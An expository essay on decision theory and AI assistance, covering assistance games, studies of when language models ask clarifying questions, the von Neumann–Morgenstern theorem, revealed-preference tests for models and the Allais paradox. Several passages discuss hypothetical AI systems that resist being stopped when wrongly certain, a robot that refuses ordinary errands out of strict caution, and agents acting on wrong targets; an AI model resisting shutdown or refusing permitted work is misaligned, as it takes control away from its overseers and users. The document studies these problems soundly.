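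A machine can be certain and wrong, which matters for safety. An assistant that is wrongly certain Marta wants refunds has no reason to let her stop it, because only doubt about its own estimate would give it one. In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave a machine 30 error-prone preferences from an artificial human. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of the artificial human's utilities never deferred, while three methods that tracked uncertainty, even roughly, all deferred in some cases.

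The theorem assumes that the machine wants only what the human wants, which is much of what safety researchers want to ensure. It can also fail when the human and the machine have different beliefs. If Marta refuses a refund because she thinks the customer is lying, an assistant that believes him may conclude that she is stingy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues, more basically, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. Benavoli and colleagues accept part of this argument and extend their model to people who find some options incomparable.

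Researchers have also had trouble solving assistance games of realistic size. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer; it trained an assistant in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the human and the assistant to both learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds.

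*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the score a designer writes for a machine as evidence of her true objectives. It assumes that she probably chose a score that leads to good results in the situations she had in mind. The machine infers which objectives would have made her choice sensible. Usually several fit, and the machine plans to avoid situations where they disagree.

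This reasoning would have helped the man with the Outcome Pump. The objectives "far from the building" and "alive" both assign high values to the kind of rescue he had in mind. A gas explosion scores high on the first but low on the second, so a machine that compared the two would have avoided it. But the machine can only make that comparison if "alive" is already among its candidate objectives.

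### When language models ask

Language models can often tell that a question is unclear and still answer it without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" (there are several films). When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, even the model that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. This gap is somewhat less striking because many of the models also called a lot of clear questions ambiguous. Answering first may also be reasonable here, since a wrong guess about a film does the user little harm.

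In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) used a points system to test the trade-off between guessing and asking. A model built structures out of coloured blocks from written instructions, gaining 10 points for a correct structure, losing 10 for a wrong one, and losing 5 for asking a question. Asking therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the model is less than 75 per cent sure. Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural guess, that the missing detail was the same as in the previous stack, was always right for Pia but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases for Lisa. An ideal builder would soon stop asking Pia questions but keep asking Lisa.

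| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the three came close to this. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, although guessing with Lisa loses over 3 points per unclear instruction on average and asking gains 5. Gemini lost about 59 points by asking Pia unnecessary questions. In a separate run without questions, both models reported clearly lower confidence after Lisa's unclear instructions than after Pia's, so they had detected the difference but didn't use it when deciding whether to ask. In a similar study, people who asked any questions did so more often with Lisa (37.1 per cent of trials) than with Pia (27.5 per cent), even though nobody answered them.

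The size of a possible loss should matter as well as its probability. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, varying how clearly an instruction stated its purpose and target and how much damage a mistake might do. Signs of possible damage only weakly affected the agents' behaviour. When the target was unclear, they often acted on the wrong one.

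An assistant can ask many questions and still miss the facts that determine the best plan. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator, modelled on 79 sessions with real people, knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, for example, the best plan depended on vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline but not on vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that didn't. Between 58 and 98 per cent of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when the models had all the facts from the start. On the 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions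 per task but learned only 37 per cent of what it needed.

Explicitly working out the value of a question seems to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. More thinking time was not a substitute, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings on a separate question-answering task. Training can also help. *CLEAT* (2026) teaches a model the value of asking. The trained model asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. In both studies, the researchers supplied the common scale by deciding what counted as success.

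Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. The running example in Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) is a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The payment records show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The user would certainly prefer that customers pay once, but doesn't know that the instruction threatens this. If the agent asked about retries, the user might give a confident but mistaken answer, so the agent has to read the records.

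Liu and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions in 100 real coding sessions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project itself. They then built 64 such tasks, on which eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the user's partial instruction than with a full specification. Models scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate before deciding what to deliver than when they carried it out literally, but they still scored lower than with the full specification.

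## How consistent choices yield a utility function

An assistant that works out what Marta meant assumes that she has utilities. Whether a person has utilities depends on how consistent her preferences are. Decision theorists have studied this by proving that numbers of a specified kind can describe any preferences that meet certain conditions. These results are called representation theorems.

### Numbering a ranking

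The simplest representation theorem needs only a ranking. Write x ≽ y when a person ranks x at least as high as y, x ≻ y when she prefers x, and x ∼ y when the two tie. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and her ranking is complete (for any two outcomes, x ≽ y or y ≽ x) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). Give each outcome the number

u(x) = how many outcomes y satisfy x ≽ y.

If x ≽ y, then by transitivity every outcome that counts towards y's number also counts towards x's, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, then x also counts towards its own number but not towards y's, so u(x) > u(y). The numbers therefore represent her ranking. For Ruth's Saturday, the dry walk gets 4, the museum 3, home 2 and the wet walk 1. Conversely, any ranking that numbers represent must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

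Counting fails if there are infinitely many outcomes, since several of them may rank above infinitely many others. We can fix the proof for any countable set, meaning one whose members can be put in a list, even an endless one. We give the first outcome on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, and define u(x) as the total weight of the outcomes that x ranks at least as high as. This total never exceeds 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

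Some sets of outcomes are too large to list, such as all the possible lengths of a life, measured exactly. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) gives a construction for such sets when the ranking has no top or bottom and there is always another outcome between any two. It requires a countable selection of outcomes that includes one between any two outcomes in the ranking. A theorem of Georg Cantor's matches this selection, in order, with the fractions. Every remaining outcome then gets the smallest number that is at least as high as all the fractions matched to outcomes ranked below it.

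Without such a selection, there may not be enough numbers to represent a person's preferences. Someone might always prefer the longer life, however small the difference, and prefer being rich to being poor only when the lengths are equal. Each exact length of life would then need its own gap on the number line, running from "poor" up to "rich". Each gap would contain a fraction that no other gap contained, but there are more lengths than fractions.

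### Four conditions on a patient's preferences

Choosing between risky treatments takes more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose Nadia has severe back pain. Treatment could end in full recovery, mild pain, severe pain or paralysed legs, and she ranks these outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Each treatment is a lottery over the four outcomes. If p and q are lotteries, αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives her p with probability α and q otherwise.

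HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* uses four conditions that N. E. Jensen formulated in 1967. They differ somewhat from those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, which did not state independence explicitly.

| Condition | Formal statement | For Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p | She can rank any two treatments, with ties allowed |
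| Transitivity | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r | If she ranks surgery at least as high as an injection, and the injection at least as high as physiotherapy, she ranks surgery at least as high as physiotherapy |
| Continuity | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 give αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r | She prefers surgery to mild pain if the risk of paralysis is small enough, and mild pain to surgery if the chance of recovery is small enough |
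| Independence | For all p, q and r, and any α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r | If she prefers surgery to the injection, she still does when either appointment has the same 10 per cent chance of falling through and leaving her in severe pain |

The case for independence is that the added lottery r makes no difference to the comparison. Nadia gets r with the same probability whichever treatment she picks, and if she gets it she is equally well off either way. Her choice should therefore depend only on how she ranks p and q. Many people's choices nevertheless violate independence, and some people also reject continuity or completeness.

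The notation also treats a 50 per cent chance of having an operation that succeeds 80 per cent of the time as the same as a 40 per cent chance of success. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption separately, as a fifth condition called reduction. A patient who dreads waiting first for news of the appointment and then for the result might not see the two lotteries as the same. To fit her into the theory, we would have to include the waiting in the description of the outcomes.

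### Building the function

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that if Nadia's preferences meet these conditions, there is a number u(x) for each outcome x such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. In symbols,

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) is the probability that p gives to x, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes.

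To find the numbers, we assign recovery the value 1 and paralysis the value 0. G(a) is an operation that leads to recovery with probability a and to paralysis otherwise.

First, Nadia must prefer an operation with a higher chance of recovery, such as G(0.8) over G(0.6). Independence makes G(0.8) better than certain paralysis, since it replaces an 80 per cent chance of paralysis with recovery, which she prefers. G(0.6) is the same lottery as a 75 per cent chance of G(0.8) and a 25 per cent chance of certain paralysis, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Moving from G(0.8) to G(0.6) therefore replaces a 25 per cent chance of G(0.8) with certain paralysis, which is worse, so by independence G(0.6) is worse than G(0.8). The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.

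Next, suppose Nadia compares the operation with mild pain for certain as the chance of recovery rises from 0 to 1. Let a* be the probability above which she prefers the operation (formally, the least upper bound of the probabilities at which she does not prefer it). If G(a*) were worse than mild pain, then by continuity the operation with a slightly higher chance of recovery would also be worse, so a* would be too low. If G(a*) were better, then by continuity the operation with a slightly lower chance would also be better, so a* would be too high. By completeness, G(a*) and mild pain must therefore tie. No other probability produces a tie, because she prefers higher chances of recovery to lower ones.

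Suppose Nadia answers 0.9 for mild pain and 0.6 when asked the same question about severe pain. These are the utilities of the two middle outcomes.

The two numbers predict a choice that nobody has asked her about. An injection would leave her in mild pain or severe pain, with equal chances, and the surgeon offers an operation with an 80 per cent chance of recovery. The prediction takes four steps:

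1. By independence, she can replace mild pain in the injection with G(0.9) and severe pain with G(0.6), because each replacement ties with what it replaces.
2. By transitivity, the injection as a whole ties with an even chance of G(0.9) or G(0.6).
3. By reduction, that lottery is an operation with a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 chance of recovery.
4. She prefers G(0.8) to G(0.75), which follows from independence, so by transitivity she prefers the surgeon's operation to the injection.

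If the chance of recovery from the operation fell to 70 per cent, she would prefer the injection.

The general proof repeats these steps. If we replace each outcome in a lottery p with its matching operation, we find that Nadia is indifferent between p and G(a), where a = Σ p(x)u(x). Since she prefers higher chances of recovery, she ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility. If she had no preference between recovery and paralysis, she would be indifferent between all four outcomes, and we could give them all the same number.

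Conversely, if expected utilities represent her ranking, she meets all four conditions. For instance, independence holds because mixing r into both lotteries multiplies both expected utilities by α and then adds the same amount to both, which preserves their order. Therefore, if a person violates any of the conditions, no utility function can represent their ranking by expected utility.

The scale can be extended to outcomes outside the original range. If Nadia learns that surgery can also cause a severe stroke, which she thinks worse than paralysis, we can ask her what chance of recovery, with a stroke otherwise, would be as good as certain paralysis. If she says 20 per cent, then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × u(stroke) = 0, so the stroke's utility is −0.25. HET Website's proof uses the same idea when there is no best or worst lottery. It takes two reference lotteries, measures everything between them,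 and then repeatedly widens the range. Each new scale is adjusted so that the reference lotteries keep the values 0 and 1, which makes the scales agree wherever they overlap.

### Only the zero and the unit are free

Another analyst might have started from different numbers. Suppose U and V both give every lottery its expected utility and both represent Nadia's preferences. Take any outcome x between paralysis (P) and recovery (R), and let a be the probability at which she is indifferent between x and G(a). Because U works by averaging, U(x) = aU(R) + (1 − a)U(P), and so

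a = (U(x) − U(P)) / (U(R) − U(P)).

The same equation holds for V, with the same a, since a comes from Nadia's answer and not from either scale. Setting the two fractions equal gives

V(x) = bU(x) + c, where b = (V(R) − V(P)) / (U(R) − U(P)) and c = V(P) − bU(P).

Here b is positive because both scales rank recovery above paralysis. A similar argument shows that outcomes outside the range satisfy the same equation. If the second analyst assigns −50 to paralysis and 150 to recovery, he must assign 130 to mild pain and 70 to severe pain.

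This result applies only to scales that work by averaging, so it does not cover squared utilities like those Arrow described.

### Proofs checked by computer

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove both directions of the theorem for finitely many outcomes using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They first released this work as *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018). Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proves existence and uniqueness in Lean, a similar program.

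These programs guarantee that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the assumptions are the ones they want. The continuity condition printed in Li's paper also applies when q ties with p. If q is p itself, the condition requires some mixture of p with a worse lottery to be better than p, which independence rules out. Only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries could meet both conditions. Jensen's wording avoids this problem because it applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r, and Parsert and Kaliszyk's version avoids it by requiring only that some mixture of p and r ties with q.

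Lean can also help researchers find such mistakes. In later work, Li and colleagues at first assumed that the difference in utility between one fixed pair of outcomes could equal any amount they chose. Using Lean, they found the mistake in a very simple model and corrected the assumption by letting the pair vary.

### What Nadia's numbers mean

On any of Nadia's scales, the step from severe pain to mild pain is three times the step from mild pain to recovery (0.3 against 0.1). This means that if she were in mild pain, she would accept a treatment that would either cure her or bring back the severe pain only if its chance of success were above 75 per cent.

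Utilities can't be compared between patients, because the unit of each patient's scale is arbitrary. Even if Omar, who has the same condition as Nadia, gave exactly the same answers, a surgeon with one open appointment could not use their utilities to decide whom to treat. Utilities also don't measure pleasure. Paralysis gets 0 on Nadia's scale, but she might enjoy most of her days in a wheelchair.

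The shape of a utility function is harder to interpret. Suppose we measure Nadia's health by her number of pain-free days each month. She is indifferent between a certain 10 days and a coin toss between none and 30. She is also indifferent between a certain 20 days and a gamble with a 77 per cent chance of 30 and a 23 per cent chance of none. If we assign a utility of 0 to no pain-free days and 1 to 30, then 10 days get 0.5 and 20 days get 0.77. Her utility rises steeply at first and then flattens as the number of days increases.

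As with Ruth's 6 for the museum, the cause could be how much good the outcomes do her, her dislike of risk, or both. We can write

u(d) = f(g(d)),

where g(d) is how good d pain-free days are for her and f is her attitude to risk about that good. Her choices between lotteries reveal only u. The table shows two ways of splitting it.

| Pain-free days | Utility | How good, if she is neutral about risk | How good, if every day is equally good |
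|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third column, going from no pain-free days to 10 does her more than twice as much good as going from 20 to 30. In the last column, the two gains are equal. Economists call a curve of this shape "risk-averse", which can mislead people into thinking they know what causes the shape.

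The same difficulty affects an argument that people often base on the theorem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets it out as follows:

1. A rational person's preferences meet the conditions.
2. If they do, some utility function represents them, and she ranks lotteries by its average.
3. That function is her true utility function.
4. Therefore a rational person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

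If "utility" means only a number that represents preferences, the third premise is true by definition, and the conclusion amounts to little more than the claim that Nadia's preferences meet the conditions. If the word means how strongly she wants something, or how good it is for her, the third premise needs a separate defence. The theorem proves that she maximises the average of some quantity, which need not be the one she cares about. It also doesn't imply that she calculates anything. Wright (2014) writes in *Utility Theory* that the theorem is about behaving "as if" one were maximising.

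Choices also do not always reveal preferences. If Nadia picks the injection, she may prefer it, or she may be indifferent and have picked at random. An offer can also change what she believes, as the textbook points out. If a doctor asks whether she would accept a 10 per cent risk of paralysis, she may conclude that her back is worse than she had thought and answer on that basis. Questions about imaginary treatments reduce this problem, but people may not actually choose as they say they would.

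### The money pump

Anyone who wants the theorem to guide rational choice has to explain why people should meet its conditions. For transitivity, the standard explanation is the money-pump argument. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, whose preferences go round in a circle. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go to the mountains, which frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go to the mountains than stay at home, which would be cowardly.

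Suppose Maurice holds a ticket to the mountains and would pay at least a cent to exchange any option for one he prefers. In a series of trades modeled on Wright's lecture, a dealer charges him a cent to switch to Rome, another to switch to staying at home, and a third to switch back to the mountains. Maurice now has the ticket he started with and is three cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

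The main reply is that Maurice would have to be short-sighted to accept all three offers. If he knows that the dealer will make these three offers and then stop, he can reason backwards. If he gave up Rome to stay at home, he would then pay to switch to the mountains. He prefers Rome to the mountains, so he will refuse the second offer. He therefore pays only one cent and goes to Rome, which he values more than what he gave up.

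A different series of offers can exploit him even if he looks ahead. The dealer tells him that he can pay a cent now to stay at home, or wait. If he waits, he can have Rome for free. If he turns that down too, he can choose between the mountains and home, both free. Maurice knows that he would choose the mountains at the last stage, so at the middle stage he would choose Rome, which he prefers to the mountains. His choice now is therefore between Rome and paying a cent to stay at home. He prefers home, so he pays the cent, although he could have stayed there for free by waiting and turning down both trips. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that arguments of this kind have long served as a basis for rationality conditions, and cites Johan Gustafsson's 2022 treatment as a recent example.

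Foresight alone therefore does not save Maurice, but he could deny that his preferences are circular. He could say that staying home instead of taking a dull tour of Rome is a different outcome from staying home instead of going to the mountains, because only the second is cowardly. He then has four outcomes, which he ranks transitively from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home instead of the mountains. This seems a fair answer, but if people could always split outcomes like this, no pattern of choices would violate transitivity. We therefore need some view of which differences matter. Cowardice plausibly matters, but the day of the week on which the dealer made his offer does not.

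### Testing a finite record of choices

Researchers can't ask Nadia about every possible lottery. They have only a finite record of what people chose, and a condition such as continuity rules nothing out when the set of options is finite. Andrews therefore recommends theorems designed for finite records, including Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which concerns what people buy at different prices and involves no risk.

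Suppose Nadia spends €40 a month on physiotherapy and swimming. In January a physiotherapy session costs €10 and a swim €5, and in February the prices are swapped. In January she buys three sessions and two swims, although two sessions and three swims would have cost €35. In February she buys two sessions and three swims, although January's combination would now have cost €35. Each month she chose the more expensive combination, and no utility function that always rises when she gets more of both can explain this.

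Suppose someone buys the combination of goods x_t at time t, when prices are p_t, and let p_t · x be the cost of a combination x at those prices. Her choice x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if she could have afforded x_s when she bought x_t, that is, if p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t. It is revealed preferred to x_s if a chain of these direct comparisons leads from x_t to x_s. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then x_t was not cheaper than x_s when she bought x_s.

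Afriat's theorem says that a record satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amounts bought makes every purchase the best she could afford. ("Concave" means that the function never curves upwards.) It is also equivalent to the existence of a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

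Here u_t is the utility of purchase t, and λ_t is roughly the utility of an extra euro at the time of that purchase. Since these inequalities are linear, a computer can quickly find values of u_t and λ_t that satisfy them, if any exist.

We can build the utility function directly from these numbers. For any combination x, U(x) is the lowest value of u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t) across all purchases in the record. The inequalities ensure that U(x_t) = u_t. Anything else she could have afforded at time t cost no more than x_t, so its U is at most u_t, which means that each purchase maximized U within her budget.

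Passing the test still leaves much about the utilities undetermined. Suppose Nadia had bought two sessions and four swims in January, and four sessions and two swims in February. Each month, the other combination would have cost €50, more than she spent, so her choices are consistent. If both λs are 1, the inequalities require only that the two utilities differ by no more than 10, so she may prefer the first combination, the second, or neither. By contrast, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes everything except the zero and the unit because it assumes that we know her preference between every pair of lotteries.

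Andrews proposes to use such theorems to test and train language models. Without having to supply the right answers, a researcher would generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers, and compute a penalty that is zero when some utility function fits them all. For purchases, he suggests Afriat's index. It counts a combination as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Nadia's inconsistent record scores 35/40, or 0.875, and a consistent one scores 1. An inconsistent record can also score 1 if a combination costs exactly as much as the buyer spent, but Andrews proves that this has zero probability when researchers draw the prices at random from a continuous range and the buyer always spends the whole budget. He would give the model one role in each batch of questions,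 since a model playing a shopper and then a pension adviser need not choose alike.

He applies the same idea to beliefs, through a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model gives an operation a 70 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of failure. Someone who treats these as fair prices for bets would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if the operation succeeds, and 40 cents for one that pays €1 if it fails. They would spend €1.10 and be certain to get back only €1. De Finetti proved that stated probabilities avoid such guaranteed losses exactly when they obey the laws of probability. A third test, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, covers beliefs and preferences together by checking whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain a series of investments.

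A model that passed every test would have probabilities and a utility function that fit its behaviour, but Andrews warns that "both could be terrible". The man with the Outcome Pump scored futures by his mother's distance from the burning building. A machine that ranked lotteries by her expected distance would meet all four of Jensen's conditions. Its choices would fit a single utility function, and no dealer could exploit it with a circle of trades, but it would still blow up the building.

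## Three choices that break the theorem's assumptions

Nadia meets all four of Jensen's conditions, but real people often don't. Critics of the theorem have focused on continuity, independence and completeness, and for each they can describe a choice that violates it but seems reasonable. The expected value of a single utility function cannot represent the preferences of someone who chooses this way, so mathematicians have looked for other ways to represent them.

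### A death against any number of headaches

Clara decides which medicines a hospital buys. A company offers her a headache drug that very occasionally kills a patient. She turns it down because she thinks no number of cured headaches is worth any risk of death, however small. When two drugs carry exactly the same risk of death, she prefers the one that cures more headaches.

Clara's preferences violate continuity. Let p be a million cured headaches and no death, q no change at all, and r one death. Clara ranks p above q and q above r, so continuity requires some probability α, less than 1, at which she prefers the gamble αp + (1 − α)r to q. But she prefers q at every α below 1, because each such gamble carries some risk of a death. Assigning a death a very large negative utility would not produce these preferences. If a death had a utility of minus one billion and a cured headache a utility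 of 1, she would accept a one in two billion risk of a death to cure a single headache.

Clara's ranking is a lexicographic ordering, so called because it works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match. If d is an option's probability of a death and h the number of headaches it can be expected to cure, then

(d, h) ≻ (d′, h′) if d < d′, or if d = d′ and h > h′.

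These pairs are points on a plane, and no function can give each point a real number that preserves Clara's order. The proof makes precise the earlier remark about long lives and fractions:

1. Suppose there were such a function, u. For each risk d between 0 and 1, consider the vertical line of options with that risk. Clara prefers (d, 1) to (d, 0), so u(d, 1) is greater than u(d, 0). Pick a fraction between these two numbers and call it f(d).
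2. Take a smaller risk d and a larger risk d′. Clara prefers (d, 0) to (d′, 1) because it is safer. Therefore f(d) > u(d, 0) > u(d′, 1) > f(d′), and the two lines have different fractions.
3. Every number between 0 and 1 would then have a fraction of its own. Cantor proved that this is impossible, because we can put all the fractions in a list, while any list of the numbers between 0 and 1 leaves some out.

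The difficulty comes from the probabilities. If Clara had to rank only outcomes that were certain, with D deaths and H cured headaches, the number −D + H/(H + 1) would represent her ranking. The second term rises with every cured headache but never reaches 1, so no number of cured headaches makes up for a death. But averaging these numbers misrepresents what she thinks about risk. A drug that cures a million headaches, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a single death, has an average of about 0.999. Doing nothing has an average of 0, so the drug ranks higher, but Clara would choose to do nothing.

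Giving a death a value of minus infinity doesn't help either. Every option with any risk of a death would then have an expected value of minus infinity, so Clara would be indifferent between a risk of one in a million and a risk of one in two.

A list of two numbers can represent a preference for avoiding deaths over curing any number of headaches. Each option gets the list [−d, h], where d is the expected number of deaths and h is the expected number of headaches cured. The option with the larger first entry ranks higher, and the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. A massage programme that cures 50 headaches and kills nobody gets [0, 50], which beats doing nothing, at [0, 0]. Both beat a drug that cures a million headaches at a one-in-a-million risk of a death, which gets [−0.000001, 1,000,000]. Each entry is an ordinary expected utility. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954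 that lists like this can represent any preferences that satisfy the theorem's other conditions but not continuity.

Benavoli and colleagues use such a list for a machine that must obey an instruction to shut down even when it has work left to do. Obedience is the first entry and the task is the second, so the machine obeys and still does its best at whatever it is allowed to do. Adding a bonus for obedience to a single score would not achieve this. The bonus would have to exceed everything the machine could gain by carrying on, and that gain grows with the number of tasks, so no fixed bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus would be large enough, but infinity plus any finite value is still infinity, so the machine would have no reason to work well.

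### Crossing the road

If Clara applied her ordering to her own life, she could never cross a road to buy aspirin, because each crossing carries some risk of death. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above all its other instructions. When told to take the car and fetch a coffee, it refuses because any drive might kill somebody.

Staying at home also carries some risk of a death, so instead of paralysing Clara, the ordering would make her do whatever carried the least risk, which is almost as bad. Two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of a death, so headaches, the second entry in her lists, would hardly ever affect her choice, even though she says she cares about them.

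She might decide to ignore any risk below one in a million. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each ask her to approve a drug with a risk of one in two million. She approves every request. If the same requests had come as one package, the combined risk would have been about one in 2,000, and she would have refused. Her decision would depend on whether the requests came separately or together.

Clara may also have mistaken her own view. Many people feel sure that no number of cured headaches could make up for a *certain* death. The formula −D + H/(H + 1), where D is the number of deaths and H the number of cured headaches, has that result. Someone who averages it over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, satisfies continuity and can still accept the small risk of death in crossing a road. But the first cured headache adds 0.5 and the second million together add only about half a millionth, which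 is awkward because those patients' headaches hurt just as much as the first.

Clara's preferences are complete and transitive, so no dealer could exploit her with a cycle of trades. The objection is that almost nobody accepts what her ordering implies, since anyone who drives to work has traded a small probability of killing a pedestrian for convenience. Strict priority is more plausible for a requirement that someone can be sure of meeting. Benavoli and colleagues think obeying a shutdown instruction is such a requirement, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as an airline does by keeping a pilot in the cockpit in case the autopilot shuts off.

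### Allais's two pairs of lotteries

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that still divides decision theorists. His main prize was 100 million old francs, which *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) puts at about $3.25 million today. We can lay out his lotteries as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

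| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D. Many people take A, which makes them rich for certain. They then take D, because an 11 per cent chance and a 10 per cent chance seem much the same, and 500 million is a lot more than 100 million.

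No utility function fits both choices. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Independence comes in at the column for tickets 12–100, where A and B pay the same as each other, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, A is identical to C, and B to D.

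### How many people choose A and D

Some economists have argued that violations like this would disappear if enough money were at stake. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 955 students in Nairobi. In the high-stakes version, the prizes were 10,000 and 50,000 Kenyan shillings (about $80 and $400), and the students reported an average income of 13,782 shillings a month. Those playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so that one could not influence the other.

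| Real stakes | Took the safer option, A over B | Took the safer option, C over D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (100 and 500 shillings) | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| High (10,000 and 50,000 shillings) | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |

Raising the stakes a hundredfold made the violations more common. If the groups were alike, the gap equals the share of people who would choose A and D minus the share who would choose B and C, so at least about 24 per cent would have chosen A and D at high stakes. Another 159 students answered both questions about the same large sums, but only hypothetically. Of these, 38.4 per cent chose A and D, 7.5 per cent chose B and C, and the other 54 per cent were consistent.

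The size of the effect depends heavily on the details of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and called the finding "fragile". The effect is more likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the riskier option divides the probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. In the experiments that paid real money, 16 per cent of participants showed Allais's pattern, according to a summary in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024). Blavatskyy and colleagues also discuss a laboratory study with small prizes in which only 5 to 8 per cent of people violated expected utility in either direction.

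Researchers also disagree about how much of the evidence is noise, mostly in the case of a related pattern called the common-ratio effect. People tend to prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair is a one-in-four chance of playing the first, so independence requires the same choice in both. But the difference in expected utility is only a quarter as large in the second pair, so a person who maximises expected utility with occasional errors will make more of them there. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that such errors bias the usual test. When they asked people to put values on the lotteries instead, they found no systematic effect.

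Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that slips can shrink a majority but should not turn it into a minority. They therefore count only the experiments in which most people choose the sure prize in the first pair and the larger prize in the second. Of the 143 experiments that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) collected in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, 41 per cent pass this stricter test and 7 per cent show the reverse pattern. In McGranaghan's own data, 10 per cent show each pattern. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that researchers have tended to pick prizes and probabilities that make the effect appear.

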